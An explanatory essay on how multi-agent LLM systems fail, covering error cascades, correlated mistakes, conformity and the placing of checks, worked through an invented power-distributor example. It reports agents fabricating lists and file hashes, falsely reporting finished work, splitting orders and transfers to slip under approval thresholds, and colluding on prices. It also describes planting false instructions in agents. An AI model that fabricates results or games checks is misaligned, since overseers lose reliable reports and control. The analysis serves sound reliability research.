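Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined how often failures arise between agents. They collected records of 1,642 complete runs from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Experts studied 150 of these records and drew up a classification of failures, which an LLM then used to label the rest. About 32 per cent of the failures fell into six types of miscoordination between agents, including withholding information, failing to ask for clarification and drifting away from the task.

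Miscoordination accounted for 32 per cent of the failures, not 32 per cent of all runs. About two-thirds of the failures had other causes, so better messages alone would not make such systems reliable. One of the six types, an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, could happen in a single agent and becomes a coordination problem when others rely on what it stated. The systems worked on coding, mathematics and general problems, using models that developers have since replaced. None of them ran infrastructure, so an electricity distributor has no reason to expect the same percentage.

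*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer classification that allows several labels for one failure, because the causes often combine. Since it draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, it can't show how often the same mistakes occur in successful runs. An operator would need to know that before using such a mistake as a warning sign.

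Structured messages with fixed fields, which the operator sets in the configuration, are part of the remedy. But Huang and colleagues found a problem that starts earlier, with the agents' instructions. In their simulations, agents did well when their assignments were very clear, and also when they were so vague that the agents had to work out the division of labour themselves. They did worst in between, when partial instructions conflicted with their attempts to adapt. If this result holds outside the simulations, an operator who only half-specifies each agent's role may get worse results than one who doesn't specify roles at all.

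### What each agent takes for granted about the others

An agent can also receive a clear message but act on a false assumption about what another agent will do with the same information. Reid and colleagues give the example of a shop with three agents. A forecaster predicts that demand for old game consoles will rise by 300 per cent. The other two agents read the forecast correctly. The stock agent orders accordingly, assuming that prices will stay the same, but the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent, which removes the demand just as the consoles arrive.

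The invented cable failure may involve something similar. The planner and the checker both worked as if another agent had confirmed the ratings, but no agent had that job. The distributor would have found the gap without running the system if it had written down what each agent could take for granted and which other agent had to make it true.

Such assumptions are often hard to separate from communication failures. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues' explanation that communication itself breaks down because agents fail to model what their peers know or need. Still, the distinction helps operators choose a repair. If a clearer message would have prevented the failure, the operator can change the message. In the shop, the forecast was already clear, so the owner would have needed to make the stock and pricing agents agree on a price before either acted.

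### Conflicting objectives under one owner

Agents in the same organisation can work against each other. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to limit the money tied up in stock. The second delays orders, so the first marks them all as critical. The second then requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

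This failure mode can get worse as agents improve, because a more capable agent is better at finding ways to reach its own target. The other failure modes mostly come from agents that are not capable enough, so the 2025 report's emphasis on unreliable models is least reassuring about this one.

In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, agents competed for a small supply of cheap computing and could pay a fee to secure a place in the queue. Two agents could end up favouring each other and delaying the rest, although nobody had told them to cooperate. In another simulation, agents selling goods gradually began to keep prices high. Warning agents against collusion or unfair behaviour often did not stop them when the simulation's rules still rewarded it. The settings were deliberately competitive, so the results show what agents can do under such incentives, not how often agents in a utility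 would do it.

A utility can create such incentives without meaning to. Suppose the distributor scores its planner on customers reconnected per hour, and its checker examines in detail only transfers above 50 amperes. A planner that keeps a record of which plans pass might split an 80-ampere transfer into two of 40. Both would pass, but the cable would still carry all 80 amperes. The map should therefore include each agent's objective and how the distributor scores it, next to the thresholds that other agents apply.

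### Where unified control ends

Everything so far assumes that one organisation controls every agent. The operator can use the map to check this assumption at each link that leads to an agent, by testing whether the operator can change that agent's settings, read its logs and stop it. If not, the operator does not control the whole system.

A rented model passes this test, but the situation changes if the summariser can question a cable manufacturer's AI agent. That agent might supply a missing rating, but the distributor could not see how it arrived at the number or stop the manufacturer from changing the agent overnight. The situation also changes if a customer's agent writes to the distributor's enquiry service.

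The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | It knows where each agent came from |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under an agreement, or a party that mediates between them | The shared rules and infrastructure |
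| Open environment | No central authority | Verification of each interaction; otherwise none |

Each tier keeps the risks of the one before it and adds others. If the distributor and its neighbours connected their agents to share spare capacity during storms, they would be in the federated tier. Each could still stop its own agents but would need an agreement to change the others' behaviour, and a neighbour might have reasons to understate its spare capacity. In an open environment, the distributor would have to contain and check every exchange, because it might not know who was responsible for the agent on the other side.

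An organisation changes tier through its deployment choices, not through advances in its technology. Because the weakest shared governance determines the tier, one outside agent can be enough to change it. The distributor could avoid some of this by publishing its notices on a web page that anyone's assistant may read and accepting no messages in return. That would keep outsiders' text away from its agents, but outsiders could still affect demand. If thousands of household assistants read that power was back and started charging cars at once, the load would still reach the feeder and show up in the forecaster's meter data.

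## Estimating how far one agent's error can spread

A dependency map shows where an error could travel. To estimate how far it is likely to spread, an operator also needs to know how often each agent makes a mistake and how often the next agent notices it. The available measurements come from laboratory tasks rather than control rooms. Simple arithmetic still shows which quantities matter most, and the experiments indicate their rough size.

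### How an invention becomes a premise

In the invented distributor's case, the trouble began when the summariser gave a cable's rating as 400 amperes although the record was blank. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of falsehood. A factuality error contradicts the world, while a faithfulness error has no support in the evidence available to the agent. The 400 was both, because the true rating was 300 and the record gave none. If the true rating had been 400, the summary would have been right by luck but still unfaithful. The distinction is useful in practice because a program can find an unfaithful figure by comparing the summary with the record, even if nobody knows the true rating.

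The planner then accepted the figure. Xie and colleagues count an agent as accepting a false claim if it repeats the claim or reaches a conclusion that would fail without it. A plan that puts 380 amperes through the cable depends on the 400-ampere figure even if it never mentions it, so searching the agents' messages for "400" could miss the spread.

At the same point, the original evidence was no longer visible, because nothing in the summary showed that the number had no source. The planner then added a margin of 20 amperes, and the checker added a pass. Both details were correct in themselves, but they made the 400 look better supported than it had on its own. When the operator closed the switch, the error caused an overload.

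This is a cascading error, and because it started with a fabrication, it is also a cascading hallucination. Here the agents only passed the error on. It would have grown if one of them had drawn a further false conclusion, such as that the adjoining sections must use the same heavy cable and could also carry 400 amperes.

An error can also outlast the task. Suppose the summariser kept notes between faults and saved the 400 in them. Correcting that evening's plan would leave the note unchanged, so the figure could reappear in any later plan that used the cable.

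### The list of 93 people

The AI Village's search for a contact list that never existed shows most of these steps in a real system. The fullest account is *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, the project that runs the Village. The four agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They worked for about two hours a day. Each had its own computer and wrote its own memory notes, and they shared a group chat that visitors could join.

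OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, had already invented a budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500, which exceeded even the invented budget. Later o3 made up the mailing list and a personal alumni Slack group. Sonnet misread the request to look up the list as an instruction to create a file, and named the empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story.

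During the four-day search that followed, Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three addresses from the venue search, and o3 eventually included some San Francisco media outlets. The agents were replacing the invented list with real ones, which had working addresses but included none of the 93 people.

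A second page, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is computed from a file's contents, so reporting one implies that the file exists and somebody has processed it. This detail is less certain than the rest because a Claude model wrote the page's narrative, AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies, and its dates do not fit the order of events in the recap.

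The agents also falsely believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. The page quotes one of the organisers telling them he thought one of them had hallucinated this "and then you all recorded it to your memory". If the same thing happened with the contact list, it would help explain why the agents kept searching after people had told them there was no list, because each agent's own notes would have contradicted what people said in the chat.

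The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed, and 23 people came to the event on 18 June 2025. AI Digest attributes the error partly to o3, which hallucinated a lot compared with the other agents, and partly to those agents, which tended to take statements at face value and save them. AI Digest also says that in another Village project, agents repeatedly reported creating entries on GitHub, a software development site, that did not exist.

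Agents do not accept everything, though. When Gemini emailed all the other agents a picture for the story, they ignored it. AI Digest is still trying to find out why only some information enters the agents' collective memory. Any single figure for how often agents accept a claim is therefore an average over very different cases.

### Errors in a chain

A simple model of a chain needs only two probabilities. Let e be the probability that an agent introduces an error, and c the probability that each later agent catches an error that is already there. With n agents, an error by the first has to get past n − 1 others, so it survives with probability (1 − c)^(n − 1). An error by the last agent has nobody left to get past. Adding these up for all the agents gives the expected number of errors in the final result:

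e × (1 − (1 − c)^n) / c

Suppose four agents each introduce an error 2 per cent of the time. If later agents catch no existing errors, the formula gives 0.08, or about 80 errors in 1,000 results. If each later agent catches a tenth of them, it gives 0.069, which is not much better. If each catches half, it gives 0.038.

Improving how well agents catch earlier mistakes also has a limit, because the last agent's own 2 per cent error rate would remain even if they caught every one. When c is 0.5, more than half of the surviving errors come from the last agent. Only a check after that agent can remove its errors.

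The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to catch and that each agent has an independent chance of catching it, which is not true of agents that share a weakness. Suppose half of all errors are obvious to every later agent and the other half are invisible to all of them, as the 400-ampere error was. The average c is still 0.5, but a chain of four agents now leaves 0.05 errors instead of 0.038. With ten agents the gap is much wider, at 0.11 against 0.04, because invisible errors accumulate at every stage.

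### Errors that branch

The chain formula gives the number of errors in the final result, but not how many agents adopt each one along the way. R, a measure borrowed from the study of epidemics, is the average number of agents that adopt an error directly from one agent. It equals the number of agents that receive the agent's output multiplied by the probability that each accepts the error. If three agents receive the output and each accepts the error with probability 0.5, R is 1.5. An average of 1.5 agents then adopt the error in the first round and 2.25 in the second, and the spread accelerates. If the probability is 0.3, R is 0.9 and each round is on average smaller than the last.

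Even with an R below 1, an error could reach every agent in a five-agent system. When R is 0.9, an error in a very large network would reach about ten agents on average before it died out, counting the one that started it.

Shared memory increases the number of recipients because an entry can affect tasks that have not started yet. Suppose an agent rereads a false note in 20 later tasks and has a 10 per cent chance of relying on it each time. On average, two tasks would be affected, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. Deleting the note early would prevent most of these errors, but correcting one plan would not.

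Xie and colleagues use a more detailed version of this model. An agent accepts a claim from each source with probability β and later drops it with probability δ. Each source adds another chance of acceptance, so if β is 0.5, an agent that hears the claim from two sources accepts it with probability 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. Early on, the error grows if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius, a number calculated from the pattern of links. For example, ρ is 3 in a group of four agents that each hear from the other three, and 0 in a chain without loops.

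According to this condition, an error can never grow in such a chain. It can still do damage, though, because it only has to pass down the line once. When Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword at the start of a chain of five agents, an average of 92 per cent of the agents had repeated it by the end. The condition would therefore be of little use to the distributor, whose agents work mostly in a chain.

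The condition can also be too pessimistic. In another experiment, strict checks on messages reduced the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents that had adopted the error by the end of the run fell from 80 to 4 per cent. The condition still predicted growth, because the estimate of δ had fallen to zero. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. An operator would learn more by measuring how often its own agents accept a false claim.

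### Experiments in which errors spread

In their main experiment on spread, Xie and colleagues used six common software frameworks to build teams of three or four agents. They planted one false statement in each team, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2 per cent had in the sixth. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

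How far the statement spread depended heavily on where it started. In two of the frameworks, worker agents communicated mainly through an orchestrator. When the researchers planted the statement in the orchestrator, it reached every agent, but when they planted it in a worker, it reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other.

These figures probably exaggerate how readily ordinary mistakes spread, because the researchers put the false statement into an agent's standing instructions, which developers train models to follow. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. It spoiled few or none of the final results in most settings, although in one framework it spoiled 46.7 per cent of the results on multi-step mathematics problems. When the claim looked like official policy, it spoiled at least 85 per cent of the results in five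 of the six frameworks.

A claim's apparent authority therefore seems to matter a great deal. This is a problem for the distributor because its summary is supposed to be authoritative, so the planner has no reason to treat a rating in it as just another opinion. The paper does not identify the model that ran the agents, so it is hard to say how newer models would behave.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They counted the rounds of work that contained the error before someone intervened, and found an average of 1.0 when the intervention came at the second step and 3.9 when it came at the sixth. A late correction therefore has more material to clean up, but the count would probably rise with time in any case, and it doesn't show that late corrections fail more often.

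### Experiments in which errors fade

Other experiments found that later agents often improve on earlier ones. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), chains of two or three agents wrote and revised answers on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 (best) to 1 by splitting it into single claims, comparing them with reference facts, and having a language model judge them as well. Over 250 runs with three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

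They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The receiving agent corrected 35.2 per cent of them and made another 19.4 per cent less wrong. It left 21.3 per cent unchanged and made 7.3 per cent worse. So errors did spread, but correction was more common.

The hallucination score improved partly because the agents deleted 11.4 per cent of the claims. In another 3.8 per cent of cases they damaged or removed a correct claim, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A summary of a power network could get a better hallucination score by omitting cable ratings, but it would then be useless for planning. A single model that could look up documents was more accurate than the chain of three, at 0.815, but had a worse hallucination score, at 0.352.

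The order of the models also explains part of the fall. In the main runs, each model's average score matches the score for one position in the chain, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains finished at about 0.27 when LLaMA went last and about 0.33 when GPT-5.3 did. But 0.33 is still lower than the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, so seeing earlier answers seems to have helped.

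Another experiment can be used to estimate c because the researcher recorded every agent's answer. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, gave 673 multiple-choice questions to chains of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table combines the two in which GPT-4o was the planner. Its last column gives the value of c at which two later agents would leave the listed share of the planner's errors in place.

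| Test | Planner's wrong answers | Wrong answers at the end | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and university entrance exams | 213 of 526 | 84 | 0.37 |
| Programming | 28 of 254 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Logic | 162 of 566 | 136 | 0.08 |

These values are slightly too low, because the later agents also spoiled some correct answers. Even so, c varies greatly between tests, and on logic it was close to the pessimistic value in the chain example. It also depended on which agents came later. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the logic test ended with 81 wrong answers, which is as many as GPT-4o made on average as planner. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, 55 remained. (Barrak's own "repair rates" are at most 10 per cent, but they appear to be shares of all questions, including those the previous agent got right, so they do not measure c.)

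Barrak's main finding is that structured handoffs, which pass answers on in a consistent, validated format, can prevent cascades. On the programming test, three Claude agents scored 61 per cent with plain handoffs and 98 per cent with structured ones. But in the structured version, the planner's answers were already about 96 per cent correct before any handoff. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the handoffs, perhaps different instructions or a clearer answer format. On the logic test, the structure made almost no difference to the same three agents.

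### From the laboratory to the control room

The agents that corrected errors in these experiments had information the distributor's planner lacks. All of Barrak's agents could read the original question, and the agents of Jamshidi and colleagues could draw on what their models had learned about photosynthesis. A model is unlikely to have learned the rating of a particular cable in a distributor's network. An agent that can't see the record can reject an invented rating only if it looks implausible, and 400 amperes was a normal figure. For errors of this kind, c is probably close to zero, even if the same agents do well in exams.

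For other errors, a control room has better checks than an exam does. Software can calculate whether a plan would push a voltage out of limits, and meters measure the current. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how often agents catch invented local facts and understate how often a well-equipped operator would catch physically impossible plans.

Experiments with planted errors also don't measure e, because the researchers supply the error themselves. Several of the models tested are old, and newer ones may invent less. An operator would have to measure this on its own records, including incomplete ones, because a test on complete records wouldn't show whether the summariser invents values for blank fields.

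### Where to put a check

Xie and colleagues tested where checking is worthwhile. They placed a program between the agents to screen their messages. It split each message into individual claims, compared these with claims it had already confirmed, and blocked any that contradicted a confirmed claim. The lightest version labeled unfamiliar claims and let them through. The medium version also verified unfamiliar claims if they came from agents that combined results or made decisions, and the strictest version verified every unfamiliar claim.

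| Checking | Runs whose final result was free of the planted error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 13,000 |
| Light | 89% | 21,000 |
| Medium | 93% | 31,000 |
| Strict | 94% | 58,000 |

The strict version, which verified everything, used nearly twice as many tokens as the medium version and prevented few additional errors. The medium version helped most in one framework with an orchestrator. When the planted claim looked like official policy, the medium version raised the share of clean results in that framework from 58 to 86 per cent, and the strict version did no better. When the program could detect false claims but not block them, only 3 per cent of results were clean. The percentages may be optimistic for other settings, because the researchers had built the knowledge base that the program used to verify claims.

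In the distributor's system, the summariser is the closest thing to an orchestrator, because the planner and the checker both depend on its output. A program could compare every rating in the summary with the equipment record before either agent received the summary. It could also recalculate the finished plan from the original records just before the plan went to the operator.

The following figures are assumptions. The forecaster, the summariser and the planner each introduce an error into 2 per cent of plans, and every later agent, including the checker, catches a tenth of the errors it receives. Each added program catches 90 per cent of the errors it can detect. The comparison can detect only the summariser's errors, while the recalculation can detect both the summariser's and the planner's.

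| Added check | Errors that reach the operator, per 1,000 plans | Do the planner and checker work from the summariser's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | Yes |
| Compare the summary with the records | 34 | Rarely |
| Recalculate the finished plan from the records | 18 | Yes |
| Both | 17 | Rarely |

The comparison stops the most spread because it catches an invented rating before any other agent has used it. Nobody spends time on a plan that has to be thrown away, and the number does not end up in anyone's notes. But the comparison cannot detect a mistake that the planner makes later. If the distributor could add only one check, it should choose the recalculation, which comes after all three agents and removes more of the errors that could lead to unsafe switching. Adding the comparison as well barely reduces those errors further, though the time it saves could be useful during a storm.

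With both checks in place, nearly 15 of the 17 remaining errors come from the forecaster. Neither program can detect a wrong forecast, because the equipment records contain no data on demand. The next check would therefore compare the forecast with the load on the neighbouring feeder just before switching. This would reveal a forecast that was already wrong, but not one that proves wrong an hour later, when people come home and turn on their heating.

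## Checking whether agreement between agents is evidence

A second opinion adds evidence only if it could have differed from the first when the first was wrong. In the invented case, the checker's approval added no evidence about the cable's rating, because the checker and the planner relied on the same summary.

Agents can reach the same wrong answer through correlated errors, which they make before they communicate because they share a model, training data, instructions or a source. They can also conform once they see one another's answers. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues call these the structural and dynamic pathways to false consensus. An operator needs to know which is at work because the remedies differ. Hiding the agents' answers from one another prevents conformity but not correlated errors.

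### Why a low rate of disagreement proves little

Either process can leave a collective blind spot, a kind of fault that none of the agents detects. Counting disagreements will not reveal it. Suppose the distributor's planner produces 1,000 plans a year, 50 of them with a serious fault, and two checkers examine every plan. To keep the sums simple, assume that neither checker rejects a sound plan.

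| Checkers | Faults each one misses | Disagreements | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each misses a tenth, independently | 5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Each misses the same tenth | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the two checkers each miss m faults, including j that both miss, they disagree on 2 × (m − j) faults. The distributor can count the disagreements but doesn't know m or j. If the checkers never disagree, the distributor can conclude only that m equals j, which is true of perfect checkers and also of checkers that miss exactly the same faults.

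A falling rate of disagreement is just as ambiguous, because it could result from the checkers improving, or from the distributor moving both to the same model or letting one see the other's verdict first. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. That is reasonable for unusual cases, but the agents will also agree on most easy ones, so an alarm at every unanimous verdict would be useless. To learn j, the distributor has to test both checkers on plans with known faults.

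### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss a fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a false figure in a summary they all read. That cause alone makes all three miss 3 per cent of faults (0.3 × 0.1). By chance, all three also miss about another 0.03 per cent. In total, all three miss about 3 per cent of faults, thirty times as many as if their misses were independent.

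Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Fleming (1975) introduced it in *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems*, to estimate how often a piece of safety equipment and its backups would fail together. If each of n checkers misses a fault with probability p, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, the probability that all of them miss it is approximately

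βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With p at 10 per cent, this gives the following shares of faults that every checker misses.

| Number of checkers | β = 0 (independent) | β = 1% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 3.0% |

When β is 30 per cent, a third checker helps little, and further checkers help hardly at all. The distributor would gain more by giving the checkers less in common, which lowers β, or by making each of them better, which lowers p. Even a small β matters if the operator relies on three checkers to stop nearly every fault. A β of 1 per cent doubles the share of faults that gets past them.

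The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause affects every checker or none. In practice, two of three agents may share a weakness that the third lacks. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures. An operator just starting to use LLM agents has no such records, so the 30 per cent used here is an assumption.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. They hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, making a majority vote extremely reliable. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

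The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people who had never worked together made mistakes on the same parts.

Separate versions were still useful. No more than eight programs failed on any one input, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. But the experiment shows that we can't multiply failure rates together just because different people built the parts.

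### Models from different companies

LLMs have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar LLMs' mistakes are. (Kim, Gu and colleagues, who compared teams of agents with single agents, are a different group.) They used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

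On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched 33 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Both *Scaling Sameness* and the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues attribute the 60 per cent figure to a study of more than 350 models, but it comes from the 71 models on Helm.

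The 60 per cent is the share of identical answers among the questions that both models got wrong. It has to be compared with 33 per cent, unlike a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities vary together and is 0 when they are independent. It also does not measure how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. Both would be wrong on about 40 questions if their errors were independent, and on 200 if they always failed on the same questions. The 60 per cent could hold in either case, as 24 identical wrong answers out of 40 or as 120 out of 200.

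A figure of this kind would be meaningless for the distributor's checkers. A checker that misses a fault can only give one wrong answer, a pass, so two checkers that both miss a fault always agree. The figure matters more for agents that supply values. If two agents each invented a number for the missing cable rating, comparing the numbers would expose the invention only if they differed. Both might well write 400, because that is the normal rating.

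Kim, Garg and colleagues also examined what made models err alike. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also tended to share more of their wrong answers, even when from different developers. The questions may explain part of this, because when a good model errs, it has probably chosen the most tempting wrong option. Either way, an operator that picks the two best models on the market should not expect them to fail differently.

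A different brand name does not guarantee a different model either. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator that buys a second model for diversity should ask the supplier what the model is based on and test it against the first.

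### Forecasts that are wrong together

The distributor's load forecaster produces numbers, so an operator might look to research on forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave the probability of a "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

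The figure is not enough to support the conclusion, because both errors in each pair are calculated from the same outcome. If two people who know nothing about the questions independently pick random probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, both will be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.89. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore compatible with a large shared bias or with very little. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that comparison would be informative only if those correlations came from the same calculation on the same questions.

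Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias. The models date from about 2024 and the questions were not about electricity demand, so the size of the bias is weak evidence of how biased a load forecaster would be. The distributor could check its own records to see whether two forecasters tend to be too low on the same evenings.

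### LLM judges that share the errors

Developers often use an LLM judge, a model that grades other models' output, because people cannot read everything. Kim, Garg and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

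If the distributor used a judge to grade the checker's verdicts, the judge would tend to approve the misses it shared with the checker, so the grades would be most inflated where the shared blind spot was worst. The researchers recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against answers that people know to be right. The distributor doesn't need a judge for planted faults, because the engineers who planted them know what the checker should have found.

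### Agents that persuade each other

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the actors. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with LLMs.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested models on 3,299 reasoning questions after showing them the answers of six other agents. When the six agents gave the same wrong answer, the five main models got wrong an average of 23.5 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly alone. When the six had been right in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer, the figure rose to 31.3 per cent.

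Weng and colleagues report a still higher rate, 47.2 per cent, for a third arrangement, in which the six agents had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, and the models rejected it. This is not conformity as defined here, but it is a separate problem, because agents may discard a correct warning from an agent with a poor record.

Models differed greatly in how often they abandoned right answers after other agents unanimously gave a wrong one. The smallest Qwen2 gave up 95 per cent of its right answers, the largest 29 per cent, and the largest Llama 3.1 only 10 per cent. Asking an agent whether the others influenced it is not a reliable test. When the researchers questioned the larger Qwen2 about 260 cases in which it had conformed, it denied any influence in 253.

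Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested when small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, give way to other participants' answers. When the other participants gave assorted wrong answers, one model stayed about as accurate as before, but its accuracy fell sharply when they all gave the same wrong answer. The drop therefore came from unanimity rather than the presence of other answers. The models were also more likely to conform on questions where they had initially been less confident, so a second opinion tends to repeat the first on hard cases, where it would be most valuable.

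All those models are now old, but the tendency persists in current ones. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on filling in the blank in a sentence. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer isn't necessarily conformity. The researchers therefore asked each question 100 times without showing any other answers, and another 100 times after telling the model that other participants had all chosen a particular word.

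| Word that the other participants chose | Average rise in how often the model chose it, with ten participants |
|---|---|
| One the model sometimes wrote on its own | 49 percentage points |
| One it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| One it never wrote, with partly the same meaning | 24 points |
| One it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 |

For words the model sometimes wrote on its own, a single other participant produced a rise of 22 points. The effect increased with more participants, up to five, and then levelled off. With ten participants, such words had the smallest effect on Claude Opus 5.5 (33 points) and the largest on Gemini 3.8 Flash (73 points).

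Moving towards another acceptable word is not a mistake, and ten sentences with a missing adjective or noun are very different from a switching plan. But the pattern is relevant to the distributor because, if it carries over, an agent would resist a colleague's claim that a cable can carry 40,000 amperes but accept the plausible but false claim that it can carry 400. Human operators are also least likely to notice plausible errors.

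Conformity can also be useful. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, when the six other agents gave the right answer, the larger Qwen2 corrected 56 per cent of the answers it had got wrong alone. An agent that ignored the others would lose these corrections. But it is a mistake for the system to count the resulting agreement as several independent opinions. If two agents adopt the first one's answer because it came first, a unanimous vote of three is about as much evidence as one agent's answer.

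### How a group loses what one member knows

The experiments described so far tested one model facing scripted answers. Huang and colleagues tested groups of agents that could influence one another over several rounds. In one test, a moderator had to choose between two remedies for a faulty phone. Software engineers had found a bug that pointed to the right remedy, but analysts who had read customers' complaints favoured the wrong one. When analysts outnumbered engineers by seven to three, the moderator chose the wrong remedy in six of eight runs, although in four of those six it had initially favoured the right one. When the numbers were reversed, it chose the wrong remedy in one of eight runs.

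In another test, seven agents that relied on popular sources and three that verified claims in specialist sources discussed a false news story, and a summarising agent then gave the verdict. It wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that it followed the majority, but in four of those six runs more agents had called the story false than true. The summarising agent may have responded to the fame of the sources instead. Counting the agents' votes would have given the right answer in those four runs.

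Labelling an agent as an authority can sway other agents as much as a majority can. In a simulated clinic, one agent worked out the correct treatment from guidelines, and a "senior clinician" agent then proposed a wrong one. An auditor and a summarising agent came next. They rejected the wrong treatment in all ten runs when their instructions didn't present the clinician as an authority. They accepted it in all ten when their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, even though those instructions also mentioned that authorities can be wrong. The samples are tiny and the cases artificial, but changing an instruction takes little effort, so the distributor should check whether its checker's instructions describe the summary as "verified" or "authoritative".

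Groups can also fail because each member holds a different part of the evidence, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of students choose between candidates for a student office. The best candidate stood out only if members combined facts each had received separately, and most groups chose someone else. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave similar tasks to LLM agents. Groups running on GPT-4.1 and five other models did worse than single agents that had all the facts.

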